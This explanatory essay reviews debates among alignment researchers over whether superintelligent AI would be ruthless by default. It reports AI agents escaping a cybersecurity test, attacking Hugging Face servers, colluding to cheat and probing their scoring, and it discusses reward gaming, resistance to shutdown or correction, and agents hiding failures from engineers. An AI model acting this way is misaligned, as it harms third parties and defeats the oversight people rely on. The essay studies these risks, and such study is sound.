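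One commenter accepts that people have these drives but raises a deeper objection based on how they evolved. Evolution favoured people who seemed to be good allies, and it produced people who mostly are. The commenter argues that faking friendship fails in the long run because others see through it and because keeping up two stories at once is hard work. If developers put AIs under similar pressure to seem trustworthy, the AIs might actually become trustworthy too, without developers copying any circuit in the human brain.

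Byrnes replies that a ruthless agent can copy any strategy that works, so it will act kindly for as long as kindness is useful to it. By this logic, a clever person who cared only about having grandchildren should have more of them than people who fall in love, so Byrnes has to explain why evolution didn't make such people common. Byrnes argues that evolution has no way to build that particular desire into a brain, and that people are too bad at long-term planning to act on it successfully, a limitation that wouldn't apply to a superintelligence. Byrnes thinks lying tires people emotionally because most of them aren't sociopaths, and not because they have to keep track of two stories, which they do easily when they discuss a television character and then the actor.

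The commenter answered that punishment could still favour honest agents if chances to cheat were rare and the penalty was large. Suppose an agent gains 1 by cheating undetected and loses 100 if caught. Cheating then has a positive expected value only when the risk of detection is below 1 in 101. An agent that knows the odds will behave well nearly all the time, but so will a ruthless agent waiting for a safe opportunity. Byrnes is therefore right that such training fails to favour honest agents over patient cheats, but whether it favours the cheats depends on how often safe opportunities come up during training.

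Natural selection shaped the human reward function over many generations, whereas developers normally write an AI agent's reward function themselves and train the agent on it. An AGI project would get a benefit like that of human evolution only if it tried many reward functions and could reliably recognise the good ones.

Byrnes treats human decency as a strong hint that a capable agent can be kind, but "not an airtight proof". Social drives might work only with a human body, a human community and a childhood at human speed, and developers could hardly provide all of these for an AI.

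### Whether imitation and search are the only explanations

Several readers asked Byrnes to justify the claim that only two explanations work. Byrnes conceded that conventional programming can also do impressive things, but doubted that it could reach superintelligence. Byrnes also reasoned that many people would be working on any other promising approach. This is a fair point about current research, but it is less convincing from someone who expects the crucial algorithm to be one that nobody has invented yet.

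One commenter proposed surprise as a third explanation, since people constantly learn from things they didn't expect, and this seems to involve neither imitation nor any dangerous pursuit of goals. Byrnes answered that surprise corrects beliefs, but that someone with accurate beliefs still needs a reason to do one thing rather than another. In an example Byrnes gave elsewhere in the discussion, a mathematician named Bob tries a proof strategy that fails, and he becomes less likely to try it on similar problems. He learns from the surprise that the strategy doesn't work, but he drops it because he wants a proof. Byrnes's reply succeeds because learning from surprise can supply most of what an agent knows without determining any of its actions.

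Another suggestion was to start with a good imitator, let it think for a long time, and train it on the best of what it writes. Byrnes expects small mistakes to enter the training data and compound with each round until the system's conclusions become nonsense. Byrnes assumes that developers are already trying this and is content to wait and see. If this method led to superintelligence, that might be good news, because the ability would have come from imitation.

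The strongest objection came from Victor Levoso, the commenter who suggested that RL on top of human imitation might lead to human-like goals. Levoso also asked whether an AI could imitate how people invent things, and so pick up both their purposefulness and their restraint.

Byrnes concedes part of this in the comments on *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, 2026). A base model may well continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat. Once the model can use tools, the same prediction can lead it to actually pursue goals, which still reflect what people tend to want. An AI can therefore both imitate and search, and its search can be humanlike because it learned to search from people.

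*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026) explains why Byrnes thinks language models that imitate human learning will stop short of large-scale invention. Suppose a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, watches an RL program learn the Atari game Breakout from scratch over a million rounds. If the transformer's weights are then frozen, it can imitate the learner only by reproducing with fixed weights what the RL program did by repeatedly changing its own. An ideal imitator able to consider every possible algorithm could do this, but no real computer could run one. Similarly, Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying category theory, but can't imitate the person's learning well enough to work out a field that doesn't exist yet.

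Critics in the comments replied that a language model needn't do everything in its frozen weights. It can write notes to itself as it works, and RL can teach it to write useful ones. If they are right, very capable AI may be able to combine search with restraint learned from imitating humans. This would not affect the case against brain-like AGI, which doesn't learn by such imitation, but it would undercut Byrnes's further claim that all routes to superintelligence are ruthless by default.

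### Whether children absorb kindness without reward

A reader of *Foom & Doom 2* questioned whether the wish to imitate always comes from reward, giving the example of object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. Infants develop it at around 8 to 12 months, apparently not for any reward. The reader suggested that they absorb it from adults who treat objects as permanent, and cited the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who argues that people acquire many of their mental tools from their culture. Children pick up language and assumptions about causes and social relations in much the same way. If they also absorb kindness this way, a brain-like AGI that grew up among people might do the same.

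Byrnes doubted the example because no child has grown up among adults who think objects vanish when covered, so nobody can tell what the adults' behavior contributes. Byrnes also cited an experiment in which chicks that had never met another animal behaved as if they understood object permanence.

A more important difference between kindness and object permanence, Byrnes argues, is that people choose to be kind each time, according to what they want overall. A child who has learned that objects persist doesn't decide in each case whether to believe it, whereas everyone has at some point thought of being mean, and there is no culture where people are honest because lying has never occurred to them. The reader largely conceded this, but maintained that culture might still shape the drives themselves by setting the conditions in which a child starts learning.

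This last possibility is hard to dismiss, because nobody has separated the effects of social drives from those of culture in ordinary children. But the objection gives less reason than it first appears to for expecting a brain-like AGI to become kind. Absorbing a culture's beliefs would improve the AGI's world model, but to become kind it would have to absorb a motive. Object permanence and grammar are not motives, so they don't show that this can happen.

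### Whether search has to crowd out everything else

Consequentialist preferences are preferences about how the world turns out, rather than about how the agent acts along the way. Byrnes expects any superintelligence to have some of these, since the best way to achieve ambitious things is to want them achieved. But he thinks it could have other preferences as well. He is more hopeful about this than Yudkowsky seems to be, though one commenter thought Byrnes had misread Yudkowsky.

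Byrnes gives the example of an AI that wants a certain person to end up with power. Its best plan may be to lock the person up somewhere safe, seize power itself and hand it over later. If the AI has the slightly different objective that the person hold power continuously, that plan fails, however hard the AI searches. An AI can therefore search hard for plans and still act with restraint, provided that its objective covers what happens along the way.

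A commenter replied that this kind of restraint may not last. Someone disgusted by insects will happily get another person to pick them up, and an AI that objects to committing murder itself might build a successor with no such objection. Byrnes answered that a person who builds a robot to murder a friend is still a bad friend, so an AI's wish to be a good friend could also stop it from building such a successor. Byrnes was unsure whether a superintelligence would keep this notion of responsibility after thinking hard about it.

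Another worry is that training will favour agents that care only about results, because they earn the most reward. Byrnes takes this seriously for brain-like AGI because the usual reward functions depend only on visible actions and outcomes, but he thinks a different kind of reward function could avoid the problem. The claim that search uses any means its objective allows is well supported. As of 2026, nobody can write a suitable objective, but that could change.

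Byrnes has also said that if a model trained by RLVR alone from random weights, with no pretraining, turned out not to be ruthless, the result would be hard to reconcile with the argument. Byrnes would "definitely feel confused", though not necessarily persuaded. The model would have to be capable enough to understand people and to profit from betraying them, since a weaker one could look harmless only because it had not found a way to betray them.

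## The view that a brain-like design would be easier to steer

Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows what reward function to give a brain-like AGI. Other researchers are encouraged that the design has a reward function for programmers to write. An animal is born with a few wants that direct a much larger learning system for the rest of its life, and a programmer who could write such wants for an AI would have a form of control that developers of language models lack.

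### How a fixed system can teach a learning one

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone makes this case in "The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience", an essay in the magazine Asterisk. He argues that AI researchers have largely mastered building networks and making them learn from errors, but have hardly explored which signals to train them on. The hopeful and gloomy views of brain-like AGI share a theory of the brain, which Marblestone takes from Byrnes. It divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which can do little at birth, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which supplies the signals that train the first.

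That theory has to explain how crude instincts can control sophisticated thoughts. Marblestone imagines his shame at making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The brainstem has no concept of a scientist, so how does it produce the bad feeling at the right moment? Byrnes's answer is a set of circuits called Thought Assessors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them. Laughter illustrates how one might work:

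1. When a parent tickles a baby, the steering subsystem detects mild signs of danger in an otherwise safe situation and triggers a laugh.
2. A Thought Assessor, which receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem, tries to predict the laugh.
3. Inputs that help the prediction keep their connections, and the others weaken.
4. As the child's concepts become more abstract, the assessor starts to respond to jokes and awkward moments, which the steering subsystem could never have recognised by itself.

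If compassion works like this, programmers would need to supply the simpler signals that attach emotion to the learned concept of "friend", but would not have to define the concept in code.

Songbirds provide some of the best evidence that a brain can compute rewards from something it has learned. In a young bird, dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the bird's memory of an older bird's song, and the error signals fade when the bird sings to a mate. Marblestone also cites a 2023 study of mice that found a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the theory places most of the steering. These findings support the idea that the brain has many specialised teaching signals, but they do not identify the ones that make people kind. Marblestone says the theory is far from validated in its details.

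Marblestone proposes that neuroscientists compare the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts, work out which signals make humans want to help each other, and use the results to design rewards for a powerful AI that keeps learning. He expects this to take huge brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. He also warns that even a perfect understanding of human steering might not carry over to a superintelligence. The essay makes a good case for looking for these steering mechanisms, but a brain-like AGI built before anyone finds them would be no easier to steer.

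### Hunger and other built-in wants

Anthony Zador, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, draws a more urgent lesson from a July 2026 incident in The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026). About 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of their isolation during a cybersecurity test, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," but went back to work when another agent urged it on.

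Zador describes this as knowing without caring. By his definitions, a system knows about a harm if it represents it internally, and cares if that knowledge changes its behaviour. He calls the good behaviour of language models a veneer that developers add in a final round of training and that comes off easily. In biological brains, by contrast, a small set of wants has lasting control over a much larger cognitive system, and Zador thinks AI safety should adopt that arrangement.

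The incident is better evidence for Zador's complaint about language models than for his remedy, since no drive-based agent of similar ability has faced the same test. His definition of caring is also too weak for alignment. An AI that hides a theft because it knows the theft is harmful would meet the definition, since the knowledge has changed its behaviour.

Hunger does have one property that a designer might want, which is that it stops. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews evidence that nerve signals tracking the state of the body reach the brain's dopamine systems and alter the reward signals there. In the theory it discusses, an action earns reward by bringing the body closer to a set point:

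r = D(h) − D(h′)

Here h is the body's state before the action, h′ is the state after it, and D measures distance from the set point. Suppose the set point for energy is 10, a meal adds 3, and D is the squared distance. For an animal at 4, the reward for eating the meal is 36 − 9 = 27. For an animal at 9, it is 1 − 4 = −3. An AI with drives like these would at some point stop seeking more, unlike the program that kept driving its boat in circles to score more points.

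However, a drive that can be satisfied can still lead an AI to take unlimited precautions to keep it satisfied. An AI that wants its battery at exactly 80% for the next century has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off and to take over the power station. Byrnes raised this problem in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) because Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, suggests building in hunger as one of the AI's drives.

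LeCun's design is a brain-inspired agent that predicts the results of possible actions and chooses those with the lowest predicted cost. Part of that cost comes from an unchangeable module, the Intrinsic Cost, which contains the agent's inborn drives. These would probably include hunger, pain and curiosity, along with others meant to make the agent kind. LeCun argues that the agent would be "controllable and steerable" because it could only pursue its built-in objectives, within guardrails its designers also built in.

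Byrnes replies that nobody knows how to write the part of the design that would make the agent kind. LeCun's paper covers it in a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess at the details. He supposes that people score video from a robot's camera for prosocial qualities, a network learns to predict the scores, and engineers freeze the network inside the Intrinsic Cost module. The agent might get excellent scores by strapping people into beds with heroin drips, so that in their delirium they keep thanking it. It might also find that films with certain odd textures score even better than real happy people. The frozen network would be scoring scenes unlike any in its training data, and the planner would be searching for scenes that the network overrates.

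A commenter objected that LeCun's module would read the world model's internal variables instead of raw video. Byrnes accepted that it might, but asked how a fixed module could read variables that change as the agent learns. This is the same problem as that of the brainstem and the admired scientist, so LeCun's design would need something like a Thought Assessor. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a sympathetic reply by another writer, also proposes changes to LeCun's design (H-JEPA) to address Byrnes's objections.

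LeCun has compared AI safety to the safety of turbojets, cars and rockets, which engineers never "solve" but keep improving. This reasonably describes how most technology becomes safe, but the approach depends on engineers being able to see and fix failures. Byrnes expects a sufficiently good planner to hide its failures.

Guardrails can also be separate from the agent's motivation. *Artificial Id* (2026) proposes giving AI agents a persistent drive while a separate authority decides which of their attempted actions may go ahead, but the full system is untested. The separation would help with an agent whose drives are slightly wrong. If the agent's motives are dangerous, Byrnes thinks that relying on such barriers means they have to hold against an agent that keeps getting cleverer.

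### Rewards that change with the user's wishes

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, propose a more flexible kind of steering. In their 2025 paper "Welcome to the Era of Experience", they predict that the next generation of AI will learn mostly from the results of its own actions. Its rewards would come from real-world measurements, such as profits, exam results or heart rate, and the user would influence which measurements count.

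As Byrnes reads the proposal, in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), the reward is something like

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

where each x is a measurement and each w is its weight. The agent learns to maximise R, while a second, smaller learning system adjusts the weights to keep the user satisfied. Someone who asks to get fitter might start with a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. If the agent nags them to walk at midnight, they complain, and the system gives less weight to steps.

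Silver has argued on a podcast that this could solve the classic problem of an AI that covers the world in paperclips because somebody asked it for paperclips. In his view, the reward would change as soon as the paperclips started to distress people. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

Byrnes objects that each of these measurements can be gamed:

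| What the reward measures | What the user wants | What might score higher |
|---|---|---|
| Steps on a fitness tracker | More exercise | Attaching the tracker to a paint shaker |
| Hours of sleep | Better rest | Drugging the user |
| Spanish exam results | Fluent Spanish | Bribing or threatening the examiner |
| The user's feedback | A satisfied user | Forcing the user to approve |

If every setting of the weights gives a capable agent a reason to do something terrible, choosing cleverly between them does not help. Byrnes calls the space of possible rewards "a 100-dimensional snake pit". Rewarding only what happens in the next hour would weaken the motive for elaborate schemes but also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

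A commenter on Byrnes's post thought that feedback would fix most of these examples. While the agent is still forming its values, it is too weak to force anyone to approve of it, so early attempts would draw complaints and it would learn not to try. This is the best defence of the proposal, but it would shift the danger from a reward that favours coercion during training to an agent that has learned to value approval and starts to coerce people once it can get away with it, when feedback could come too late to prevent a takeover.

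Another commenter suggested that developers will have to solve reward gaming anyway, because an AI that cheats on its tasks is not very useful, and that the same tools would help with safety. Byrnes replied in 2025 that ordinary debugging would probably fix the lying and cheating of models like OpenAI's o3 very soon. The attack on Hugging Face a year later suggests that he was too optimistic, even about language models.

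Sutton's more recent public remarks are about whether to fear AI at all. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he told a conference in September 2025 that certain people and organisations stoke that fear because they benefit from it. NUS News reports that he called the development of AI an "unalloyed good". Byrnes has not changed his position either. *My AGI safety research* (2026), published in December, describes the same main threat he has worked on since 2019.

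### One step instead of two

Byrnes thinks programmers would have an advantage over evolution. Evolution shaped human behaviour in two steps. Over many generations it selected inborn drives, such as hunger and the sex drive, and over each lifetime those drives shaped what a person came to want. The programmers of a brain-like AGI would write its drives directly, so only the second step would remain.

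This is one of Byrnes's reasons for being less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, who treats contraception as a warning about what happens when a training process selects an AI for its results. *Foom & Doom 2* interprets Yudkowsky as expecting both steps to recur in AI. Developers, like evolution, would then reward outcomes and get whatever drives happened to produce them. Byrnes thinks one step is "probably better" than two, or at least different.

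The advantage is real, but counting steps exaggerates it. Contraception is an example of failure at the first step, since the sex drive still works as evolution built it but no longer reliably leads to children. Marblestone explains that evolution had to rely on such substitutes because a reward for reproducing would come far too late to teach a young animal anything. Programmers who want an AI to make a company flourish over ten years face the same difficulty and will also be tempted to reward something that shows up sooner. But they can foresee some of the ways a substitute will fail, and they can rewrite it in an afternoon if the agent still lets them.

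### Control over rewards and control over wants

Programmers design a brain-like AGI's reward function, but the agent chooses plans using a value function that it has to learn, and the two functions can disagree. For example, many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicts. In Byrnes's terms, their value function rates the drug as bad even though their reward function would rate it as good.

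The update rule from the coffee robot explains how this can last. Suppose someone rates taking the drug at −5, the experience would give a reward of 10, and the learning rate is 0.5. If we ignore anything that happens later, one dose would raise the rating to −5 + 0.5 × [10 − (−5)] = 2.5, and the person would now want the drug. But because the rating is −5, they never take the dose, and the update never happens. Avoiding the drug is sensible for the person, but it is a bad sign for a programmer because an AGI could avoid a correction to its values for the same reason.

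People who do become addicted show the opposite failure. Their wants follow the reward signal closely, but the drug triggers that signal without providing any of the things the signal evolved to promote. Marblestone describes addiction as a failure of the brain's internal teaching. Making an AGI's wants follow its rewards more closely would therefore fix the first problem but worsen the second, unless the reward function were already right.

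Some people lack compassion despite growing up in loving homes, and their cases are evidence both for and against the steering view. They suggest that inborn drives matter more than upbringing, which supports the hope of controlling an AI by writing its drives. But they also suggest that kind treatment cannot make up for a missing drive. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people have innate social drives, so even evolution may fail to produce them in a few people out of every hundred. Developers would probably run many copies of a single AGI, so a mistake in its reward function would affect every copy.

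Drives also have less lasting control over people than Zador's argument requires. People fast for their religion and go on hunger strike, and some take drugs that reduce their appetite. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the high. Byrnes describes this as people editing their own reward function to match their values. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) proposes grounding an AI's goals in a few unlearned directives, and says that safety depends critically on choosing the right ones. It points to a design called MicroPsi that prevents such editing, because the agent's thinking can change its goals and priorities but cannot directly change its underlying needs. This restriction would stop the agent from rewriting its needs, but the agent could still avoid situations that would change its mind.

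Programmers might do better by working on the value function directly, since a brain-like AGI would have one as a separate component. In the discussion of LeCun's design, Byrnes said that knowing where the value function and the world model are stored, and what each does, changes which interventions engineers might consider. A commenter doubted that the two would stay separate, since value judgements could end up in the world model during training, and the planner could develop preferences of its own. Byrnes thinks such failures are unlikely in this type of system and can be prevented, though a lot depends on the design's details.

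## The view that both end up equally dangerous

Some researchers think an AI's design matters less as it becomes more powerful. A language model may start out kinder than a brain-like AGI, but on this view either would be very dangerous once it could outthink humanity.

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* distinguishes two camps of people worried about AI. The larger camp puts the chance of human extinction from AI somewhere between 5% and 50%, and thinks a ruthless superintelligence would most likely come from carelessness, competition or bad actors. The smaller camp, which includes Byrnes, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects one by default. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years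 left. All three expect superintelligence to be ruthless by default, but they disagree about why, and so about what we can learn from today's language models.

### Byrnes's either-or

Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world inside, and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. He asks whether the models would have built new sciences, and then further sciences on top of those. Humanity did something like this between 30,000 BC and today, with nobody outside supplying the answers. Byrnes thinks a superintelligence would have to be able to do it too, and he sees two possibilities for language models.

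- They may keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation. Byrnes thinks they would then never pass the box test, and somebody would eventually build a different kind of AI that could, because the market for it would be worth a quadrillion dollars.
- Alternatively, somebody may change language models so that they pass. Byrnes argues that the models would then need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and that only goal-directed search could do this reliably for centuries. The protection that came from imitating people would be lost.

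Either way, the superintelligence that arrives will be ruthless unless someone has invented a way to prevent it. Byrnes expects the new design to come first, and in his December 2026 research review he still describes the brain's learning algorithm as more powerful than language models. If this either-or claim is right, language models' safer start matters only until superintelligence arrives.

One objection is that developers may never need the more dangerous design. A commenter on the June post *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (Byrnes, 2026) suggested that language models might become good enough to satisfy developers, or to end the competition to build anything stronger. This is possible, but everyone who could profit from a stronger system would have to hold back.

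Language models might also help make the next design safe. Byrnes doubts they would change much, because capable humans could do this research now and mostly choose not to. He guesses about 1,000 times more money and effort goes into making RL agents powerful than into making them safe. This imbalance is a reason to expect too little safety research, but cheap AI labour could still help the few people who want to do it.

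The either-or also barely covers AI that is dangerous without being superintelligent. Byrnes himself points out that Stalin gained control over 200 million people with only human-level intelligence. A language model could fail the box test and still be able to seize power, so showing that language models have a ceiling would not show that they are safe.

### Alien motives

Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar conclusion without relying on the difference between imitation and search. The main thesis of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that everyone will die if anybody builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in *IABIED*, a reference page on the book). That covers a language model and would also cover a brain-like AGI trained with anything like today's RL.

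Their argument starts from the fact that developers do not write an AI's motives. Training adjusts a network until its behaviour scores well, and many different motives could produce the same behaviour. A chatbot that learns to give replies its users rate highly might want the users to flourish, or want their approval, or want conversations with a certain pattern of words that happened to go with high ratings. All three motives could lead to the same helpful replies in training. A superintelligence with the last motive might prefer to talk with puppets, which would produce the right words more reliably than people do.

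Yudkowsky and Soares think that people would welcome only a tiny fraction of the motives that training could produce. *The Problem* (Bensinger and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI statement that both men signed, says that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals and that these would very likely be the wrong ones.

On this view, a model that sounds human is not reassuring, because it may be like Yudkowsky's actress, who can play characters unlike herself. Byrnes thinks imitating humans gives protection that goal-directed training later removes, while Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it ever gave any.

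The analogy with evolution gives their argument mixed support. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, one writer counts humans as a spectacular success by evolution's standards, scoring more than 10,000 where a typical great ape species scores 1. The other replies that people plainly don't spread their genes as widely as they could, and often knowingly choose to do other things. Both points are correct. Substitutes such as the sex drive can serve evolution's purpose for a very long time, but a creature can also understand that purpose without adopting it. The second point matters more for AI, because a superintelligence might need to act against its designers' purpose only once to cause a disaster.

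Byrnes makes two objections to this case in the June post. The first is his earlier objection to the actress comparison, that Yudkowsky and Soares have not taken in how strange pretraining is. The second is that the evidence supports saying that future models may scheme against people, but not that they definitely will. Language models are nice and obedient in some situations, and mean, defiant or just weird in others.

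Other critics, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), reject the book's case altogether, arguing in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that it lacks empirical support. As their title suggests, the theory is hard to test, which is a real weakness. Bad behaviour by a model seems to confirm it, but a believer can dismiss good behaviour by saying that the model is not yet powerful enough to show its real motives. Good behaviour from today's models can therefore do little to settle the question, though this does not make the theory false.

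Bad behaviour by AI agents does not settle the question either. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a review published on the book's first anniversary, describes how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. The agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, chose leaders, and investigated their own mortality. METR, an independent evaluator, found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test was scored.

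The incident is strong evidence that polite language models can do serious harm. It is weaker evidence that their motives are alien in the way the book describes, because Byrnes would also expect training that rewards results to produce an interest in scoring, and people choose leaders too.

A commenter who thought Byrnes had misread Yudkowsky and Soares gave a simpler reason for treating the two designs alike, which was that language models are safe now only because they are not superintelligent. The commenter imagined giving safety researchers a black box that runs a brain-like algorithm at the level of an average person, and letting them freely choose its training data and rewards. The commenter expected the researchers to have it behaving well within six months, using much the same methods as for language models. They would succeed by trial and error, but the commenter thought the same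 errors with a superintelligent box would kill everyone.

The thought experiment assumes that the weak brain-like system would be easy to train, and nobody has been able to try.

The view that design matters little also has an optimistic form. Another of Byrnes's commenters expected a brain-like AI to pass through years of weaker versions, during which customers would refuse to buy unsafe products and companies would learn to fix them, as they are doing with language models. Customers can reject products whose failures they notice, but an AI clever enough to scheme would also be good at being a product people want to buy.

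### Agents that combine the two designs

In all these arguments, language models and brain-like AGI are separate, but they may not stay that way. Seth Herd, a safety researcher who replied to Byrnes's June post, agrees that language models won't become superintelligent by themselves. But Herd expects them to reach what people usually call AGI once developers add memory, continual learning and better control over their own thinking, and doubts that any of these additions needs a breakthrough.

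An office assistant could use a language model to draft several plans for organising a conference and a second network, trained on how earlier plans turned out, to score them. It would carry out the highest-scoring plan and keep notes on what went wrong. Each night, RL would adjust both networks based on the day's results. The assistant would then have a planner, a learned value function and lasting change from reward, much like the coffee robot, but unlike the robot it would have started with habits and knowledge learned from human writing.

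Herd thinks that language models are aligned well enough for what they do now, but that their alignment might not survive reflection or a lot of additional RL. An agent that remembers its conclusions could think about what it really wants, notice that its goals differ from what its developers intended, and act on the difference. Byrnes mocked the idea that a language model might "wake up" and turn against people. Herd suggests a less mystical reading, in which a model wakes up by becoming reflective and continuous in the way people are.

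Herd hopes that continual learning would mostly improve an agent's knowledge of the world while its values became stable, as one might expect of a good person who became smarter, but says this is a hope and not a plan.

Engineers could also attach a language model to a brain-like agent. Another commenter on the June post proposed using the model's knowledge of human values to define the agent's goal. The reply was that a superintelligence searching for whatever a language model would rate most highly will generally find something other than what people value. Greenblatt expected future systems like MuZero to contain language models, which also suggests some kind of mixture.

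A hybrid can inherit the weaknesses of both designs as easily as their strengths. Knowing which part of it chooses its actions, and how that part was trained, is more useful than classifying it as a language model or a brain-like AGI. The office assistant might be fairly safe if its plans still resembled what a decent organiser would do and the scoring network only broke ties. If the scoring network instead chose one plan from a million drafts, the assistant would behave much more like the household AGI that drugged its owner's tea, and its knowledge of people would make it better at avoiding detection.

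### Whether human-like goals could survive

Levoso's suggestion that RL on top of human imitation might leave an AI with human-like goals is the main reply to the view that both designs end up equally dangerous. Another commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* applied this idea to character training, which developers already use to teach a model a consistent set of values and ways of behaving. The commenter hoped this could produce AIs like very good scientists and entrepreneurs, who pursue ambitious goals but are careful around anything dangerous. The commenter gave this character a more than 50% chance of surviving further training, and was more nervous about superintelligence but still hopeful.

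Byrnes answered much as he had answered Levoso, saying that whatever decides which new ideas to keep would gradually dilute the niceness from pretraining.

In response, the commenter proposed continuing character training as the model learns. If each round of learning adds as much training data as pretraining contained, pretraining makes up only 1% of the total after 99 rounds. But if a tenth of each round is character training, pretraining and character training together still make up about 11%, and their combined share never falls below 10%.

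This answers the claim that good influences must shrink to nothing, but character training's share of the data doesn't by itself determine how much influence it has. If decent and ruthless ways of succeeding earn the same reward, a little character training might be enough to favour the decent ones. If ruthlessness earns more, the other 90% of the training works against the character training in every round.

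The commenter also argued that people learn in light of the values they already have. Someone who sets out to build a successful charity gets better at raising money, but will usually notice if the fundraising starts to harm the people it was meant to help. An AI with a good character might correct itself in the same way. Byrnes would attribute this self-correction in people to social drives, which keep giving them a reason to care about the harm. An AI would also need a continuing reason to care, and it is uncertain whether its original character could provide one.

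In the June post, Byrnes is more sympathetic to this hope for language models short of superintelligence. Companies could fix the avoidable mistakes they keep making, such as using faulty training tasks that reward cheating. They could also limit RLVR, or follow it with a round in which conscientious experts spend hours judging each answer. Byrnes has no strong opinion on whether these measures would be enough. He complains that people who expect language models to go on to invent new sciences by themselves rarely explain what would guide the learning, and so overlook the point at which he expects the niceness to disappear.

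### What each view predicts

| View | What should happen as language models improve | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | They stay fairly decent while imitation supplies most of their ability, and ruthlessness comes with a new design or much more goal-directed training | A highly capable AI that owes almost nothing to human text and still treats people well |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Alien motives take over once a model is powerful enough to act on them, whatever its training method | Very little that anyone could observe before superintelligence |
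| Herd | They turn into hybrids step by step, and their alignment becomes less stable as they learn and reflect | Agents that learn for years without any shift in their goals |
| Supporters of character training | A decent character lasts through heavy RL if developers keep reinforcing it | Careful character training that stops working as RL increases |

Byrnes says he would "PROBABLY feel confused" if RL changed a model so much that its written reasoning was no longer recognisable in any language, and the model still wasn't ruthless. He might also be confused if a well-behaved model succeeded in ways that its base model had almost no chance of producing, such as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, however cleverly anyone sampled from it. Either result would suggest that the model's good behaviour had remained after most of what it learned by imitation was gone.

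## How much of a language model's behaviour still comes from imitation

If language models are safer because they imitate people, it matters how much of their behaviour still comes from imitation. In 2025 Byrnes put the share at about 99%. He says in *Foom & Doom 2* that when a language model does something skilful, it is almost always because a person would have done much the same in similar circumstances. He attributes the other 1% to post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. His claim is about the source of a model's abilities and may not apply to the source of its motives.

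### Byrnes's calculation

Byrnes supports the 99% figure with a partly made-up example, in which someone asks a model for a difficult mathematical proof. A network with random weights would produce a correct one with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises the probability to 0.1%, RLHF or RLAIF raises it to 1%, and RLVR raises it to 30%.

One way to compare these stages is to count how many times each doubles the probability. Each doubling is one bit, so a stage that raises the probability from p to q contributes log₂(q/p) bits. Pretraining raises it from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 10⁻³, which is log₂(10⁴⁷), or about 156 bits.

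| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Bits supplied | Share of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 | 95% |
| RLHF or RLAIF | 1% | 3.3 | 2% |
| RLVR | 30% | 4.9 | 3% |

Pretraining therefore supplies 95% of the 164 bits, less than Byrnes's 99%. But the percentage means little, because it depends on the length of the proof. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 10⁻⁵⁰ is the chance that a random network writes one particular text of just ten tokens. For one particular proof of 1,000 tokens, the chance is 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. If the other figures stay the same, pretraining's share rises to 99.95%, even though RL still contributes the same number of bits.

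Most of the information a model learns in pretraining is needed for any proof, such as how to write words instead of gibberish. Byrnes returned to the subject in July 2026 with *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, and a commenter there pointed out that pretraining also teaches a model facts that have nothing to do with alignment, such as which pastry a particular bakery sells. The commenter suspected that a model's goals and general ways of reasoning take very little information to specify, much as a complete RL training program fits into 500 lines of code.

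Changing a model's motives might take few bits, as the earlier pie-chart example shows. After RLHF, about 5% of that model's behaviour was nice only until an opportunity for betrayal arose. Raising this share to 95% would take log₂(19), or 4.2 bits, which is less than RLVR supplies in the proof example. A model could therefore get 95% of its ability from imitation and still get most of its motives from RL. Whether RLVR would have this effect depends on how much extra reward treachery earns.

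Byrnes called the commenter's overall position "very reasonable". He doesn't know how to work out from first principles how fast RL dilutes a model's niceness. His own claim that RLVR is still a small influence gives him a reason to worry, because RLVR already causes obvious misbehaviour and more of it should be worse.

### Whether RL adds abilities or selects them

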